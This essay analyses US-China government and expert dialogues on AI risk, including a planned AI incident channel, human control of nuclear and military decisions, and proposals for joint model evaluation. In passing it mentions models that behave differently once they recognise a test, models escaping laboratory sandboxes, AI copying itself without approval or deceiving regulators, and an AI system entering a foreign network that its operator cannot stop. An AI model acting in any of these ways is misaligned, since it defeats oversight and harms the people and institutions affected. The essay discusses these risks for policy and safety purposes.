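In Lima that November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Official discussion of AI risk stopped for two years after the Geneva meeting, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter. Donald Trump and Xi met in Busan in 2025, and Sun reports that both sides said they would continue to advance cooperation on AI.

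China and the United States agreed to restart government talks on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the planned talks one of the visit's three most important achievements and expected them to begin within four to eight weeks. About four months passed before the two teams discussed AI, during trade consultations on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington in September, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

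After the Washington summit, China and the United States both issued statements by 26 September saying they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree*, 2026). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. The AI agreement is missing from early accounts such as *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), which said on 25 September that the presidents had finished without a formal agreement on AI, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand. Late that night, the White House published a fact sheet that recorded an agreement on the line.

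The agreement had few details. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel or what a notification would contain. The two governments also used different names for the dialogue. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to use that term for AI. The Chinese Foreign Ministry announced a "China-US AI Dialogue", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

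At a briefing on 28 September, a foreign reporter said that China had always wanted broad, multilateral governance of AI, but that the new mechanism looked more like the American preference for warnings between a few parties. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel, according to Sputnik's Chinese service. Ten days later another spokesperson, Mao Ning, would not say when the dialogue would take place or who would attend, and told a reporter to ask "the competent department", according to Beijing Daily.

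On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight, as reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

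The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement, as this American official described it, covers far more than the Lima statement, which was only about nuclear weapons. But "involved" is a weaker word than "control", because an officer who switches on a drone is involved in whatever it attacks hours later.

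It is unclear whether officials also held a separate AI session in November. IANS took the promised "next exchange" to mean the presidents' own meeting in Shenzhen (*Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026).

### What did the unofficial talks cause?

Kahl said in January 2025 that the two teams had found they agreed on keeping humans in control of nuclear launch decisions, and that they were "proud" when the presidents endorsed the principle in the Lima statement. Forrest went further and said this progress came from publishing a common glossary.

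Forrest's version is hard to believe. The teams published separate glossaries only three months before the presidents met, and the two texts define human control differently. Kahl's version is compatible with the evidence, but so is the view that the presidents would have agreed anyway. The United States, Britain and France had already committed to human control in a working paper for the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Su and Yuan had found Chinese experts close to a consensus on the same point by 2023. In its newsletter, Concordia AI credits the official Geneva talks with producing the Lima statement and doesn't mention the unofficial ones. Its evidence is no stronger than Kahl's, since both infer a cause from the order of events.

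Better evidence would be an official's testimony that a memo from the dialogue had changed a draft, or a distinctive phrase from the dialogue in the presidents' text. Neither Kahl nor Forrest offered such evidence, and it may never appear, because one purpose of the talks is to let governments disown them. Edelman says governments have "total deniability" over what the experts discuss. This lets the experts explore ideas safely but makes their influence very difficult to document.

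The same problem arises with the incident channel. Xiao called for a communication mechanism for AI incidents in an essay of 12 May 2026, and the governments agreed on one four months later. But Kyle Chan of Brookings had suggested a hotline in January, and diplomats could also have taken the idea from the Cold War. Events probably mattered more than either proposal. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that high-level concern rose in both countries after Anthropic's Mythos model appeared in April. An essay published in May by the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of China's oldest foreign policy think tanks, also cited Mythos.

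The unofficial dialogue continued while official talks on AI risk were frozen. The teams met in Munich in February 2025 and February 2026, and those meetings led to CISS's collection on misuse. When the presidents wanted talks again, both countries had people who had already worked through the subject with their counterparts. Edelman says that officials rely on outside experts for such groundwork because they have little time for "100-hour dialogues" or 50-page studies. Some of these people are still close to the process. 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, consulted "core participants" of the unofficial talks for its preview of the November agenda, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What Will China and the US Discuss in November's AI Dialogue?"). This is evidence that they are well informed, but not that they set the agenda.

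### What Xiao and Sun propose

Xiao considers a sweeping framework for cooperation unrealistic. In her May essay, which Concordia AI's newsletter summarises, she asks the two countries for exchanges on how to evaluate AI safety, joint or parallel exercises on AI risks, more work on terminology, and the incident channel. She wants the channel because governments will find it harder to tell a malfunction from an attack as AI systems become more autonomous.

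Her proposal on testing is harder than it looks, because a good test for whether a model can help someone make a pathogen contains a list of dangerous questions, and a laboratory that learns how its rival tests models may also learn how to build better ones. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, speaking at a Brookings event in October, suggested topics that avoid much of this difficulty, including how to test a model that behaves differently once it recognises a test and how to build a "sandbox", a closed computing environment that a model can't escape. Each government would gain if the other's laboratories did these things well.

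Sun wants to widen the Lima statement. He proposes that China and the United States first persuade Britain, France and Russia to adopt its principle, and take it to the United Nations. Only Russia would be making a new commitment, since Britain and France had already accepted the principle in the 2022 working paper. Sun would then extend it to other "strategic systems with high deterrence potential", a phrase he leaves for unofficial talks to define. The hard cases would include missiles that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Covering them would restrict weapons that armies expect to use in an ordinary war, but excluding them would mean a machine could launch one without the other side knowing which kind of warhead it carried.

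He also wants to make the principle more detailed. He thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command is unrealistic, and that the two countries should divide nuclear operations into steps and identify the risk at each one. They might, for example, let AI sort satellite images for signs of a launch, require an officer to check the original images before anyone reports an attack, and keep AI out of the order to fire. This would address a danger that the Lima statement leaves open, that a human makes the final decision based on a machine's mistake, though outsiders could not easily check whether either side followed the rule.

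Sun told China Daily that he wants the governments to name the departments responsible for the incident channel, decide which incidents require notification, and regularly bring officials and technical experts together (*Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks*, 2026). His colleague Zhou Bo wants clear conditions for when one side should contact the other. The governments announced the channel two days after these remarks appeared but did not publicly settle any of these points.

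Cai Cuihong of Fudan favours exchanging incident reports and evaluation methods, but says China won't accept being "folded passively" into risk-assessment frameworks that the United States has defined alone. American negotiators will probably meet this objection again, and Bessent's plan to discuss how to assess models before deployment could easily prompt it.

### Where the two countries' documents agree

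The 2025 study *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* used a more systematic method to find topics. Its eight researchers collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in April 2024, including regulations, standards, company white papers and reports on new models. They read the documents line by line in the original languages and sorted 430 passages by the risk or governance method each discussed. They called an overlap "strong" if nearly all the material agreed, "moderate" if there were also important differences, and "weak" if the two sides mostly understood or emphasised the issue differently.

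| Overlap | Risks | Methods of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Systems that fail in unusual conditions; bias; decisions nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; model evaluations; testing by simulated attack |
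| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

The dangers that most concern Xiao and Sun are in the moderate row, and the study's material on chemical weapons shows why. American documents focus on whether a model makes it easier to build a weapon than the internet already does. A Chinese government think tank tests whether models help with hazardous chemicals, but it classified this under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. A 2024 Chinese standard mentioned AI-assisted chemical and biological weapons, but a later draft dropped the reference. Both countries can therefore say they test for chemical risks, even though they look for different things.

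The researchers recommend different forums for different topics. Governments would discuss how to evaluate dangerous capabilities and how to keep advanced AI from non-state actors, which Bessent named as the purpose of the talks a year later. Standards bodies would handle the reliability of commercial products, and companies would work on labels for AI-generated content. Unofficial talks would cover newer ideas, such as registering models above a certain level of computing power.

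The study is more useful for identifying what the two sides can discuss easily than what they most need to discuss, as the researchers acknowledge in their list of limitations. Much of the American evidence comes from a Biden executive order that Trump has since rescinded. The researchers also didn't measure how consistently different people would sort the same passages. Their list of risks had no category for military uses of AI, so the findings have little bearing on Sun's nuclear proposals.

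### Other channels

Other unofficial dialogues exist alongside the Brookings one. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together scientists, including some from China and the United States. At a meeting in Beijing, they named red lines for AI systems, such as copying themselves without human approval or deceiving regulators. Yale Law School and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences run a dialogue between lawyers.

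Other dialogues are known as "track 1.5" because they include serving officials. About 40 people attended one in Beijing in August 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold third Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing* (2026). The Communist Party's International Department and the Asia Society, an American non-profit, hosted it, and the subjects included AI, trade, health and food security. A meeting like that reaches more officials than the Brookings dialogue does, but it covers too many subjects to spend a day on one technical question, such as what happens when a drone loses its radio link.

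### Objections

A former vice minister leads CISS, retired officers worked on its glossary, and Kahl ran policy at the Pentagon, so some critics object that these experts are hardly independent. Chinese participants in particular may repeat their government's existing views. But an expert with no connection to a ministry can't tell the other side what the ministry might accept or carry ideas back to it. Chan says that any serious exchange needs a "green light from the top in China". The Chinese experts also disagree among themselves on at least some subjects. Xiao described a fierce debate in China over whether AGI is near. The critics' objection is still a good reason not to treat agreement between the two teams as evidence that either government has changed its position.

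Another objection is that governments can't rely much on promises that nobody can check. Lu Chuanying drew this lesson from cybersecurity, where governments spent years negotiating rules of responsible behaviour and then accused one another of breaking them, because nobody could easily verify what the others had done. He expects AI safety to go better because it is more technical and no government wants to lose control of its own systems. His reasoning applies to accidents but not to promises about weapons, which a government may want to break. James Andrew Lewis, an American who has negotiated with China, answered "no" in October when asked whether arms control was a suitable framework for AI at this stage. He would discuss standards and principles instead.

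Some useful measures don't need verification. If Washington warns Beijing that a model has escaped from an American laboratory, Chinese engineers can look for it in their own networks. If Sheehan's experts find a better way to build a sandbox, each country can use it without knowing whether the other does. The presidents' promises about human control do need verification, because a government that believed a false promise would be worse off than if it had received none.

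Export controls cause the most practical trouble. Washington tightened its restrictions on advanced chips just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same week, China News Service reported, Mao Ning of the Chinese Foreign Ministry criticised "closed and exclusive" small circles when a reporter asked about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains. Chinese officials may reasonably wonder why Washington wants to cooperate on the safety of models it is trying to stop China from building.

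Edelman answers that the talks rest on common interests and can survive without trust, as some Soviet-American talks did. The presidents met in Shenzhen despite the new restrictions, which supports his view. But common interests may not be enough for every topic. A warning about an escaped model helps whoever receives it, even if the sender is a rival. An exchange on how to evaluate models requires engineers to reveal something about their work, and they will reveal less to a country that may use it against them.

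Supporters of the talks can make this worse. Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the American embassy in Beijing, defended them in July as a way to learn about China's AI. She asked whether Americans wanted to be cut off from understanding Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. Her argument is well suited to persuading sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Chinese participants a good reason to say as little as possible.

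### Practical lessons

Judging by the record, talks are better suited to topics on which each side benefits from the other's competence than to the question of whose military AI is better. Suitable topics include accidents that cross borders, models that escape from laboratories, and terrorists who want a pathogen. Hass blames the failure in Geneva on the two delegations' different agendas, so before officials meet, experts could usefully draft an agenda that both governments would recognise.

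Participants should be chosen according to who will have to act. The unofficial dialogue developed around weapons and the laws of war, so its participants include former defence officials, lawyers and retired officers. The new government talks began alongside trade negotiations, the treasury secretary leads them on the American side, and they concern models owned by private companies. The next scenario exercise should therefore include engineers from those companies and officials from whichever departments will take the calls. If the Chinese players didn't know whom to call, the exercise would reveal more about the new channel than another statement of principles would.

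Many researchers use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, while the White House now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. If a Chinese chatbot of ordinary ability broke into an American hospital's network, an American official could call that an "SI incident" and a Chinese official could truthfully say that no superintelligence was involved. The two sides would do better to list the events that require a call, in terms that don't depend on how intelligent the system is. An entry might read, "An AI system has entered a computer network in the other country without permission, and its operator cannot stop it within an hour."

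The promises about human control need similar treatment. "Humans should always be involved" could mean that a person approves each target, chooses the area where a weapon may attack, or only switches it on. Experts could write out those three meanings in both languages and ask each government which it accepts. If the answers differ, the two armed forces should know that before a crisis.
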